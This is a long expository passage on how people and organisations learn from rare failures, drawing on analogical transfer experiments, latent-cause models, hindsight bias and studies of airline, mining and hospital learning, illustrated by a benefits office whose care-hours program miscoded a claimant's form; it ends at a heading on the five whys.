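Telling people a principle may not help much if they have seen only one example of it. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, gave students a single story and asked some to summarise it, told others the principle behind it, and showed others a diagram. None of these helped much, according to the summary of the paper on CAUSEweb, a website for statistics teachers. When students instead read two stories and described how they were alike, many worked out the general pattern themselves. The better their description, the more likely they were to solve the radiation problem. The stated principle and the diagram also helped a good deal when students had two stories.

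Catrambone and Holyoak then asked whether the second story helped by itself or only when students compared it with the first. Their students read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at the same moment. Half wrote down how the stories were alike, while the others only summarised each one. In a second experiment, the researchers put either 30 minutes of unrelated work or a week between the stories and the problem. The table shows how many students found the solution unaided, and how many had found it by the end, after a hint.

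| When students tried the problem | Compared the stories: unaided | Compared: by the end | Did not compare: unaided | Did not compare: by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 47% | 68% | 16% | 74% |
| After 30 minutes of other work | 11% | 71% | 10% | 58% |
| After a week, in another room | 7% | 47% | 6% | 38% |

When students tried the problem immediately, comparison tripled the share who solved it unaided. It did not affect how many could solve it after a hint, so its benefit lay in helping students notice that the stories were relevant. Catrambone and Holyoak acknowledge that part of the benefit may have come from doing more work on the stories. In the second experiment, they had the students who did not compare the stories summarise them twice to even out the effort, but so few in any group solved the problem unaided that the result cannot show whether the extra work mattered.

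After spending half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study, students who had compared the stories did no better unaided than students who had never read any. This delay matters for offices, because staff who compare two failures in a meeting might not apply the lesson to a decision the next day.

Comparison has also helped on tasks closer to real work. Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught novices negotiating strategies from written cases. One was the contingent contract, in which two sides who disagree about a future event make the payment depend on the outcome. People who compared two cases used the strategy markedly more often than people who studied the same cases separately, and the more help they had comparing the cases, the more often they used it in a face-to-face negotiation.

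In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, management students either compared two cases or wrote advice for the person in each. The students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy when they negotiated. None of the students who wrote advice mentioned a parallel between the cases, although both appeared on the same page, and the quality of their advice did not predict how they later negotiated. An organisation that writes good recommendations about one failure at a time may therefore learn little that it can use on the next.

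Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) described comparison as the best-established way to get people to transfer an underlying pattern from one situation to another.

The benefits office has two failures to compare, the woman's lifting entry and the man's early end date. The man's case didn't involve nurses or handwriting, so the comparison drops them from the lesson and leaves only the fact that the trial gave no warning of either mistake. If the office instead compared the woman's case with an odd handwritten entry about eating, handwriting would stay in the lesson, and the staff would probably arrive at the class-wide rule. On this reasoning, the choice of cases decides how broad the lesson is. Catrambone and Holyoak found no such effect. Students who read two military stories did no better or worse than students who read one military and one firefighting story. But this was the experiment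 in which almost nobody solved the problem unaided, so it could hardly have shown a difference.

### Whether examples should be abstract

Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler (2008) argued in *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math* that teachers might do better to remove details that hide the principle. They taught undergraduates a rule for combining three elements that works like adding on a clock with three hours, so that 1 and 2 make 0, and 2 and 2 make 1. Some students learned it with arbitrary symbols. Others learned it by working out how much liquid was left over after filling whole measuring cups, and some of these students also had examples with pizzas or tennis balls.

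All the students then had to apply the same rule in an invented children's game. Those who had learned it with symbols answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly. Those who had learned it from concrete examples answered about half or fewer correctly, however many examples they had seen. Asking students to compare two concrete examples helped some of them a great deal and the rest hardly at all, which is weaker support for comparison than the negotiation studies provide.

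Dirk De Bock and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?* (2011) and got the same result. But the game students were tested on used arbitrary objects, so it resembled the symbols more than the cups. When they tested students on a new concrete situation, those who had learned from concrete examples did transfer what they knew. The students' explanations also made the researchers doubt that the symbols had taught the mathematical idea.

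In *The Disappearing "Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (2020), Dragan Trninic, Manu Kapur and Tanmay Sinha slightly improved the original concrete examples. Students who used the improved versions did at least as well as students who used symbols. The researchers concluded that the original examples had been poor.

The dispute therefore does not show that abstract teaching is better in general, and it is more useful to ask what the learner will face later. Clerks at the benefits office will face forms and claimants, so they have a fair chance of applying a rule learned from forms and claimants to the next case. A programmer designing a new system may find a bare statement more useful, such as "a program must not turn an unreadable value into a valid one". These examples are extrapolated from arithmetic lessons, and neither the concrete nor the abstract version helps unless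 the person recognises when it applies.

### How a large surprise can leave a belief intact

People can also learn from a failure without changing the belief it should have changed, by treating the failure as a different kind of event. *Latent-cause inference* is a mathematical account of how this happens. Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv (2010) developed it in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* to explain how animals learn. The learner assumes that events have hidden causes and infers whether a familiar cause or a new one produced each event. It then updates its beliefs about that cause.

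Suppose nurses recheck 1,000 awards every month, and for nine months they have found about 20 wrong each time, give or take 5. The office treats these as ordinary months with one cause behind them. It now has the tenth month's figure.

The office starts with the probability of each cause before it saw the figure. Models of this kind give more probability to causes that have operated often, and always give some to a new one. With the setting from the earlier example, which gave a 5% chance of a new kind of fault after nine faults, the tenth month has a 95% chance of being ordinary and a 5% chance of having a new cause.

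The office then asks how likely the figure would be under each cause. In an ordinary month, the number of wrong awards follows a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 5, so 30 would be unusual and 60 practically impossible. The office doesn't know how many wrong awards a new cause would produce, so it treats every number from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, at about 0.1% each.

Bayes' rule combines the two. Finally, the office revises its estimate for ordinary months, weighting the tenth month by the probability it assigns to that month being ordinary. If that probability is 33%, the tenth month counts as 33% of a full month.

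| Wrong awards in the tenth month | Chance of a new cause | New estimate for an ordinary month | Estimate from averaging all ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 35 | 6% | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 67% | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 20.0 | 24.0 |

A moderately bad month raises the office's estimate of its ordinary error rate, but a terrible month leaves the estimate unchanged because the office attributes the errors to something else. This differs from the earlier result that a less probable failure should change belief more, because the earlier office chose from a fixed list of explanations, one of which was that its estimates were unreliable. Here the office can invent an explanation that covers only the terrible month.

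Gershman, Niv and colleagues found something similar in rats. A rat learns to fear a tone that repeatedly comes just before a shock. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear fades, but it often returns later. On the latent-cause account, the sudden absence of shocks is so surprising that the rat assigns it to a new cause and leaves the old association intact. In *Gradual Extinction Prevents the Return of Fear* (2013), the researchers made the shocks gradually rarer instead of stopping them at once. Each change was small enough for the rat to assign it to the old cause, and the fear was less likely to return.

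Keeping the old estimate can be right. If a faulty software update ruined the tenth month and the vendor has withdrawn it, 20 is still the best guess for an ordinary month. But the office has learned that the other cause exists, and under the same model there is about a 10% chance that the eleventh month will be another exception. Many people who call a failure an exception keep the old estimate and also expect no more exceptions.

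### Reasons to call something an exception

People can usually find some detail that sets an awkward case apart. Social psychologists use the term *subtyping* for putting someone who contradicts a stereotype into a separate group and leaving the stereotype unchanged. In *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson (1995) had people read about an introverted lawyer, who contradicted their stereotype of lawyers as outgoing. Those who read nothing else about him came to see lawyers as less outgoing. Those who also read that he worked for a small firm did not, and neither did those who read that the firm was large. The size of the firm had nothing to do with introversion, but it gave readers a reason to think he wasn't a typical lawyer.

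The same researchers found in *When Exceptions Prove the Rule* (1997) that extreme exceptions can change a stereotype less than moderate ones. Among people who already held a strong stereotype, an extreme exception could even strengthen it. This resembles the office's tenth month, when 60 wrong awards changed its estimate less than 35 did.

The woman's case offers several grounds for subtyping. She has severe spasms, her nurse typed an unusual answer, and the nurse may have been new. The spasms matter because they led to the unusual answer, and they point to other claimants whom the trial could have missed. The nurse's inexperience matters only if experienced nurses never type such answers. An office can test whether a detail matters by asking whether the program would have been right if that detail had been different.

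People draw too narrow a lesson from a failure when they give weight to irrelevant differences between cases. They can also draw too broad a lesson by overlooking relevant differences, as Longoni and colleagues' participants may have done when they treated two states' algorithms as alike.

### Responses to evidence that does not fit

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways scientists and students respond to evidence that contradicts their theories. The table applies each to the benefits office, whose theory is that the program gives each claimant a 98% chance of getting the right number of hours.

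| Response | What the office might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Nobody reads the clerk's note about the call |
| Reject it | The manager decides that the clerk misread the screen |
| Exclude it from the theory's subject | The manager treats form-filling as a matter for the nurses, with no bearing on the program's accuracy |
| Set it aside for later | The manager accepts that it happened and expects someone to explain it one day |
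| Reinterpret it | The manager agrees that the hours were wrong but blames the nurse for typing "2+" |
| Change a minor part of the theory | The office repairs the lifting field and still relies on the 98% |
| Change the theory | The office stops treating 98% as every claimant's chance of the right hours |

The office gives up the failed belief only in the last response. The case-specific rule, one row above, is a minor change that protects the main theory. Any of the seven can be sensible, since clerks do misread screens and nurses do make mistakes. But the first six are risky because each lets the office feel that it has dealt with the call.

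Mathematicians respond to counterexamples in similar ways, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos described in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). His example is the formula that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

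A mathematician can reply that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid and tighten the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. Another reply is to list the hollow cube as an exception, or to claim the formula only for a set of solids that seem safe. Lakatos calls this *exception-barring*. Neither reply explains why the formula fails for the hollow cube.

Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. In one proof, the mathematician imagines that the solid's surface is rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. This fails for the hollow cube, because removing an outer face leaves the inner surface as a separate piece. The mathematician makes this step a condition of the theorem, which now covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat in this way. The condition also excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, for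 which the formula gives 0. The frame looks nothing like a hollow cube, so a list of exceptions based on the cube would not have included it.

The office could treat its launch decision in the same way. It had argued that the program matched the nurses for 98% of past claimants, that new claimants would resemble past ones, and that each new claimant therefore had a 98% chance of the right hours. Monster-barring would mean declaring that "2+" was never a valid answer, and exception-barring would mean claiming 98% accuracy for everything except the lifting field. The faulty step was treating the average over everyone as the chance for each person. Once the office sees this, it can also expect trouble with claimants whose needs have nothing to do with lifting. But while a mathematician has a written proof to search, the office can search its argument only if someone wrote down, before the program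 failed, why the office trusted it.

### How hindsight makes a lesson smaller

If nobody wrote down what they expected before a failure, staff must rely on memory, and memory changes once they know the outcome. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told that one of the other outcomes had happened also raised its estimated likelihood, whether or not it really had. Participants judged details that fitted the reported outcome more relevant, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

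It is reasonable to think a British victory was more likely after learning that the British won, but in a further experiment Fischhoff found that people also overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome.

Remembering a failure as less surprising than it was can shrink the lesson, because a less surprising failure should change belief less. In the earlier example, an office thought a failure had a 1% chance of happening if its estimates were reliable, and after one failure it was 45% sure they were unreliable. If the manager now remembers that 1% as 10%, the same failure would make the office only 8% sure that its estimates were unreliable.

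After a failure, people also tend to see one obvious warning and one easy remedy, as Yudkowsky argued about the *Challenger* accident. Taleb made a related point about the commission on the September 11th attacks. He wrote that investigators should compare negligence over one danger with the normal rate of negligence over all the dangers people could have guarded against, including those that never materialised.

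Taleb's own examples have the same problem. Locked, bulletproof cockpit doors would have stopped the hijackers, and a stronger force in the Ardennes might have stopped the Germans, but both measures are easier to identify now than they were beforehand. Criticising a past lesson as too specific requires some estimate of how many other dangers a broader lesson would have had to cover.

### What makes a principle usable

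Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got students to solve the radiation problem unaided a week later and in a different setting. They gave students three stories instead of two. They replaced the open request to describe similarities with detailed questions about the parts of the stories that mattered to the solution. They also reworded the radiation problem slightly to bring out a feature it shared with the stories.

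An office could copy the first two changes fairly easily. It could set three failures side by side and ask the same questions about each, such as what the staff had assumed and why the trial had not revealed the mistake. The Gick and Holyoak study of 1983 suggests that it should also state the principle in a sentence, since this helped students who had seen more than one case. An office with only one failure of its own could borrow others from the collections of past failures that some organisations keep.

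Rewording the problem is harder, because the office can't control what form the next failure will take. But it can decide what its staff read when they make a decision. If the form for approving a new program asks which kinds of claimant were rare in the trial, the question gives staff a hint when they need it. A hint was the most effective aid in these experiments. Among students who had read two stories without comparing them, it raised the share who solved the problem from 16% to 74%.

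The researchers who gave those hints knew that the story applied. People in an office have no guarantee that an earlier case applies, and a principle that comes to mind too readily can mislead them. In one of their 1980 experiments, Gick and Holyoak had students solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That would not work, because the rays would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. In another experiment, students who had read the general's story proposed fewer solutions of other kinds than students who had read nothing.

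A principle should therefore come with a way to tell where it stops applying. The benefits office can get one from its trial. All 20 of the trial's wrong awards could have gone to one group of 20 claimants. But at most 20% of awards could have been wrong in a group that made up 10% of the trial, and at most 4% in a group that made up half. So the approval form can include the size of each group of claimants in the trial, and staff can divide 2% by each group's share of the trial to get the highest error rate the program could have had with that group. They can then test only the groups for which this rate is alarming. Someone still has to think of the groups, though, and before the woman's call nobody at the office would have listed people whose nurses type plus signs.

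## How organisations interpret rare failures

If the benefits office adds a question about rare kinds of claimant to its approval form, a clerk who joins five years later will ask it without having heard of the woman whose "2+" became 0. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes roughly this process, in which members of an organisation draw conclusions from past events and build them into routines that guide what people do later.

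Argyris and Schön point out in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* that an organisation can lose a lesson when the few members who understand it leave. Most of the nurses interviewed for *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* said they never reported near misses to their unit as a group. They tended to warn one another in WeChat messages, which were hard to consult later.

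Before staff can write a routine, they have to decide what happened and why, and after a rare failure they have very little evidence.

### Getting more out of one event

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organisations learn when they have only one event to go on, or none. They describe how people can study the event in more detail or add to it by simulating experience they have not had.

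The office counts the woman's call as one failure, but more than one thing went wrong before it. The program changed an answer without a warning, and nobody read the letter that cut her hours before it went out. Either fault could harm claimants whose problem has nothing to do with lifting, so the staff can learn about several parts of the system from one call. They can't learn from it how often letters go out unread.

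The staff can also collect several interpretations of the same event, since the nurse, the programmer, the woman and her lawyer would probably each explain it differently. March and colleagues add that organisations can use experience to discover what they want. The office may realise that it minds one cut of 23 hours far more than 20 small errors, although it counted every wrong award equally in its trial.

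An organisation can gain more experience of a rare failure by studying near misses. Suppose the clerks search the stored forms and find 30 more entries that the program had turned into 0. These errors didn't change any awards, because the claimants' other answers already entitled them to the maximum, but the office now has 31 cases of the fault to study.

A near miss can be hard to interpret. If a clerk had caught the woman's letter before it went out, one colleague could have taken this as proof that the office catches its mistakes, and another as proof that the program makes dangerous mistakes. The right interpretation depends on how the clerk came to see the letter. If clerks read every letter, the check works. If they read one in ten, about nine mistakes go out for every one they catch.

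Staff can also imagine how events might have gone differently, for example if the woman had been unable to use a telephone, or if the nurse had typed "two". With software, they can often run the imagined case and see the result. Airlines do something similar in simulators, but *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) notes that too many combinations of events could cause trouble for anyone to simulate them all. Somebody also has to think of a case, such as typing "two", before the office can test it.

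Organisations can also learn from ordinary work. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that airlines have fewer accidents to learn from as they get better at preventing them, and it recommends learning from all operations. At the benefits office, this could mean watching 50 routine visits to see what nurses do when an answer doesn't fit the form.

Without such efforts, people tend to concentrate on a few critical incidents. March and colleagues suggest that an incident becomes critical because of its place in history, its place in the development of people's beliefs, or its power as a metaphor. A memorable failure is not necessarily informative. The woman's "2+" makes a better story than the man's award that ended a month early, but in the earlier calculation it was his case that raised the manager's belief that the estimates were unreliable from 32% to 95%.

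### Agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right

March and colleagues saw a tension between agreeing on an interpretation of history and interpreting it correctly. Organisations need agreement to act. If each clerk at a benefits office has their own theory of a failure and checks a different field, new staff won't learn a consistent practice, and the office won't be able to tell which check helped.

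But the explanation that everyone can accept may not be the true one. If the manager, the vendor and the nurses met after the woman's call, they might agree that nurses must type whole numbers, because this rule costs almost nothing and lets them avoid criticising the program or the trial.

A year without another complaint may then seem to prove them right. Argyris and Schön discuss what March called *superstitious learning*, in which people conclude that one event caused another because it came first. If complaints like the woman's arrive at random, once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that none will arrive in the first year, even if the new instruction has no effect. March suggested that managers are drawn to such lessons because the lessons reinforce a belief that managers are in control.

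Argyris and Schön describe factions that settle a conflict because one is more powerful, or because neither can win, and understand the problem no better afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan cite research suggesting that groups with diverse information argue constructively and so analyse complex problems better.

Everyone in the office could follow the whole-number instruction while still disagreeing about what caused the failure. The minutes would record the competing explanations and what each predicts. For example, if the programmer thinks the fault lies in the conversion step, the minutes would include the prediction that "n/a" on a hospital form also turns into 0, which a clerk could check that afternoon.

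People may also disagree because they are asking different questions. In *Experiencing the Improbable* (2009), Joseph Lampel, Jamal Shamsie and Zur Shapira distinguish two views of rare events. One treats a rare event as a probability, usually calculated from how often it happens, and the other treats it as something unique that people have to make sense of. A statistician at the office might see one complaint among thousands of awards, while a nurse sees proof that the form cannot describe some patients. Applying Bayes' rule draws on both views, because judging how probable a failure was under each explanation requires some account of how it came about.

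### Correcting the action or changing the standard

Argyris and Schön distinguish two kinds of learning by what people change. In *single-loop learning*, people change what they do, or the assumptions behind it, but keep the values by which they judge success. In *double-loop learning*, they change those values too. A thermostat that opens a valve to keep a room at 20 degrees is like single-loop learning, and a person changing its setting to 18 is like double-loop learning.

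People often describe double-loop learning as questioning the assumptions behind an action. Argyris and Schön's definition is stricter, because single-loop learning can also involve changed assumptions. This difference affects how to classify the office's possible lessons.

| Lesson | What the office changes | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific rule | Clerks check the lifting field | Single-loop |
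| Class-wide rule | The program stops and asks a person whenever it can't read an entry | Single-loop |
| General principle about the estimate | Staff stop taking 98% as every claimant's chance of the right hours, and test rare groups separately | Single-loop on the strict definition, double-loop on the looser one |
| General principle that becomes a new standard | The office refuses any program that does much worse for one group, even if its average is higher | Double-loop |

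The two rules correct how the office pursues accuracy. The principle about the estimate corrects what the staff believe about accuracy, but they could accept it and still buy the program with the best average. Only the last row changes what the office means by a good program.

Argyris and Schön's main example is a chemical company that sets up a research division to grow. The division succeeds, but its inventions suit consumer products, which the company has never sold. Making the division more productive would further disrupt the predictable business that managers also want, so they have to reconsider how much they value growth and predictability. The benefits office would be in a similar position if it wanted both a uniform procedure and fair treatment for claimants whom no uniform procedure fits.

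A deeper lesson is not necessarily a better one. Argyris and Schön say that single-loop learning is enough when people can correct an error within their existing values, and that double-loop learning, which changes those values, may have undesirable results. For example, a minister who decides after one call that no program may ever cut anyone's hours has changed the standard but also overgeneralised.

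### Whether accidents fall after failures

Haunschild and Sullivan used accident figures to study whether an airline learned more when its past accidents had varied causes or similar ones. They covered 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997.

The researchers sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety with an entropy formula, −Σ p × ln(p), where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. An accident whose causes all fall in one category scores 0.

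Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes over the previous three years went on to have fewer accidents and incidents, after allowing for size, age, profits, severity and the number of past events. A difference of one standard deviation in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.1. Repeated errors of one kind did not reduce later errors of that kind, except among accidents with a single cause.

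One executive told the researchers about two accidents at the same airline within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and ice caused an accident. In the second, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on a plane's engines, which lost their oil in flight. Either accident alone could have ended with a reprimand for the people involved. Because the two were so different, the airline looked for something they shared, and found a culture that pushed staff to leave on time. Comparing two stories had a similar effect in the psychology experiments, but here the cases came from the airline's own record.

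The benefit of variety appeared mainly in specialist airlines, which flew few types of plane. The largest carriers seemed to learn from the industry's experience instead. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organisations already have more information than they can use, and that one department may not know what another has learned.

Pilot errors also fell after accidents with varied causes, as did errors by ground crew, flight attendants and maintenance staff. Equipment faults and errors by air traffic controllers did not. This is what one would expect if airlines were learning, because they have more control over their own staff than over controllers. But an airline with few accidents can't have had many different causes, and the number of accidents was closely correlated with the variety of their causes (0.82 across accidents), so statistical controls may not have fully separated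 the two.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how the numbers of past successes and failures affected the chance that a rocket-launching organisation's next launch would fail. They concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly, and that the size of a failure affected learning. Desai's university, the University of Colorado Denver, went further in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), announcing that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run.

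Organisations that forget lessons more slowly still forget them. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted best when they counted only accidents from the previous three years and gave older ones less weight, with an accident two years back counting two-thirds as much as one from the year before. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Yet Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) observe that the causes resembled those of the *Challenger* accident 17 years earlier, which NASA had also investigated at length.

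Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) examines whether coal mining companies learn from their own disasters, other companies' disasters, and minor accidents. His university, BYU, reported that his study of decades of mine disasters found that mining became safer after them. He expected the 2007 collapse at Crandall Canyon in Utah, which killed nine people, to make that type of mining safer across the country.

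Other research on American coal mines suggests that the effects of a disaster are more local. *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014) reports that less severe accidents became less common in the state where a disaster happened, but finds no significant effect nationwide. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (2015) reports that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. Productivity fell by 11%, and there was some evidence that mines employed more managers.

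Such a fall need not mean that anyone understood the disaster better. The researchers treated a nearby disaster as raising the cost of future accidents for a mine. Managers who fear inspections and fines may slow down and supervise more closely without learning why the other mine collapsed. The state boundary is a reason to suspect this, because a lesson about mining methods should also help similar mines in other states. The researchers estimated that the production lost to these precautions was worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety, so mines and regulators may have responded too broadly, though the figure depends on the value the researchers assigned to a life.

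### What accident counts can show

In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder found a serious problem with a common way of measuring learning. They simulated 1,000 operations, each with a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before, so no learning was possible. They then estimated how the chance of failure depended on the numbers of past successes and failures, as many studies of learning do. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of random data, and in most of them past failures appeared to make future ones significantly less likely.

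To see why, take all the operations that come after exactly three failures. They are a run of successes that ends with the fourth failure, because at that point the count moves to four. Every completed run ends this way, so among operations with the same number of past failures, the failure always comes after the most successes. The calculation therefore links past successes with a higher risk. Since the real risk never changes, it has to link past failures with a lower risk to balance this. (There is a separate problem. Running totals of this kind also make the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable.)

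Bennett and Snyder applied the usual method to records of American liver transplants. It produced strong evidence that centres learned from deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the method finds in random data. When they looked at what followed each death, they found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient had died within a day of the previous transplant at a centre, the next patient's risk of dying was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the usual 1% or so.

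Their alternative has limits too. They tracked the next ten transplants, which cover roughly three months at an average of about nine days apart. A hospital that took a year to investigate a death and change its procedures would appear to have learned nothing. A temporary problem, such as a shortage of nurses, could also cause two deaths in a row and hide anything the hospital learned from the first.

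Bennett and Snyder cite the rocket and airline studies as examples of this kind of method, but they don't claim to have refuted either. The rocket study looks more vulnerable to the flaw, because it used running totals of successes and failures and its main finding is the one that random data tend to produce. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study counted events over three years instead of an airline's whole history, and it focused mainly on the variety of causes. Bennett and Snyder also cite a study in which individual heart surgeons improved with their own successes and got worse after their own failures. The flaw is an unlikely explanation for that result, because it tends to produce the opposite.

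Incident counts can also mislead. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* notes that when managers are committed to safety, reported incidents may rise while actual incidents fall. Reported airline incidents rose after the American aviation regulator introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984, which is one reason Haunschild and Sullivan analysed accidents separately.

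Serious accidents are also too rare to reveal small changes in risk quickly. In the period Haunschild and Sullivan studied, a fatal accident occurred about once in 3 million flights. If the risk rose to one in 2 million, a standard statistical test would need roughly 120 million flights to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An airline could therefore forget an important lesson years before anyone saw the effect in the accident figures.

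Even a real fall in accidents doesn't show how broadly an organisation has applied the lesson of a failure. If the benefits office goes two years without complaints, it may have fixed how the system converts unreadable entries, or it may have fixed only the lifting field and been lucky with the others.

### Why people call a failure a one-off

In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009), William Starbuck concludes that people seldom learn effectively from rare events, though active efforts to do so can bring significant benefits. In his account, people who try to learn from a rare event see many peculiar details and outside influences, so they find little that applies to the rest of the organisation. They also feel uncertain, and respond by thinking wishfully, relying on their prior beliefs, searching for more data, or trying to impress an audience. Starbuck considers prior beliefs the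 most important factor, because people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn.

Concorde may be an example of one organisation failing to learn from another's warning. Haunschild and Sullivan recount that investigators of the Air France crash in 2000 discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. The two airlines flew the same aircraft, so it would be hard to argue that the concern applied only to British Airways.

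Some failures that look like bad luck have a general cause. March and colleagues note that the way organisations make decisions leads to over-optimistic expectations. Suppose an office tests five programs on 1,000 claimants each and buys the one with the best score. If all five are really 97% accurate, the best score will still average about 97.6% by chance. In use, the program will make about a quarter more mistakes than the office expected. The manager might blame new staff or an unusual month, but the same thing would tend to happen with any program the office chose this way.

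Marlys Christianson and colleagues are more hopeful in *Learning Through Rare Events* (2009), a study of the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Museum. In 2003, a snowstorm brought the museum's roof down onto the collection while staff were preparing a fair for the 175th anniversary of American railways. They argue that rare events interrupt ordinary work and so "expose weaknesses" people had not noticed and abilities they had not used. Staff became better at interpreting events, working with others and reorganising, and eventually came to see the museum as a visitor attraction.

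On this view, the most valuable result of a rare failure may be that an organisation can handle the next one better. The museum's new skills would be useful in crises unrelated to snow, such as a fire or a financial crisis. But this is a single organisation, and one that recovered, and the researchers relied partly on interviews, in which people may remember the past as more orderly than it was. The case is compatible with Starbuck's account, since he doesn't deny that such learning is possible.

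The museum's staff also could not avoid the evidence, because the roof had collapsed onto the trains. After most software failures, by contrast, people can carry on as before. Once the clerk had restored the woman's hours, for example, the benefits office could have returned to normal the same day.

### Who gains from a narrow or a broad reading

People who interpret a failure often have a stake in the answer, and blame gives them a reason to keep the lesson narrow. Haunschild and Sullivan describe a strong tendency in aviation to blame the pilot. Once an airline has fired or moved the pilot, managers tend to assume that the problem is gone. The business scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy, and they usually answered 2% to 5%. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. These figures are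 impressions, but Edmondson thinks many failures go unreported as a result of this blame.

Fear of blame may also stop the people closest to a failure from learning. In a study cited by Haunschild and Sullivan, Michael Morris and Paul Moore found that private pilots tended to learn more from accidents than commercial pilots did, and attributed the difference to commercial pilots having to answer to supervisors. A nurse who expects a reprimand for typing "2+" has good reason to call it a slip, although the office most needs to hear that nurses type such things all the time.

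Concern for reputation also affects how senior people interpret failures. Argyris and Schön describe organisations whose members learn to respond to errors by scapegoating and by treating important problems as taboo. Haunschild and Sullivan draw on earlier research suggesting that the more political an organisation is, the more its investigations protect powerful people. At the benefits office, the manager who approved the trial would probably prefer to hear that the fault was limited to one field.

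Liability gives an office a financial reason to treat a failure as isolated. If it says that the lifting field was faulty, it owes one woman some hours of care. If it says that its accuracy figure was unreliable, it invites a claim from everyone whose hours the program cut. In Arkansas, a lawsuit revealed the vendor's mistake over diabetes. This is consistent with defendants not volunteering evidence of a wider fault, though nobody may have looked. The threat of liability can have the opposite effect on an organisation that has not yet had the accident. Coal mines became more cautious when a nearby disaster made their own future accidents look more expensive.

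Rivals and critics may gain when a failure is interpreted more broadly. An aviation writer quoted by Haunschild and Sullivan observed that safety initiatives affect airlines unequally, so each airline promotes or fights them according to what "best suits" it. The same could easily happen with software. A vendor whose program already rejects unreadable entries would benefit if every state required this, while one whose program has the same fault would prefer to call the woman's case a local mistake.

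Critics also have an interest in drawing broad lessons from failures. Lawyers for the claimants in Arkansas and the charity for people with motor neurone disease in Australia both argued that the trouble went beyond individual decisions. Their interest didn't make them wrong, and in Arkansas the separate mistakes over diabetes and cerebral palsy were good evidence that the lawyers were right.

The staff can allow for the interests of the vendor and its competitors by comparing how likely each statement would be if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a competitor would call the fault widespread 90% of the time if it was, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The accusation then favours a widespread fault by only 1.5 to 1. Suppose the vendor would admit to a widespread fault 30% of the time if there was one, and 1% of the time if there wasn't. An admission would then favour a widespread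 fault by 30 to 1. If the vendor would call the fault isolated 99% of the time when it was, and 70% of the time when it wasn't, the staff would learn very little from that claim, which favours an isolated fault by only about 1.4 to 1.

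## From investigation to recommendation to fix

Staff who have allowed for everyone's interests still have to find out what caused a failure, recommend a change and make it. The lesson can become narrower at each step. An investigator at the benefits office might find that the program turns any unreadable entry into 0, and recommend that clerks check all the handwritten fields. The clerks, short of time, might then check only the lifting field.

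Much of the research on how investigations lead to recommendations and fixes comes from hospitals, because many health systems expect an investigation after serious harm. The usual method is *root cause analysis*, which health care borrowed from engineering in the 1990s. *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* describes it as a set of tools, including the five whys and the fault tree. Investigators who choose different tools can draw different lessons from the same incident.

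### Asking why five times

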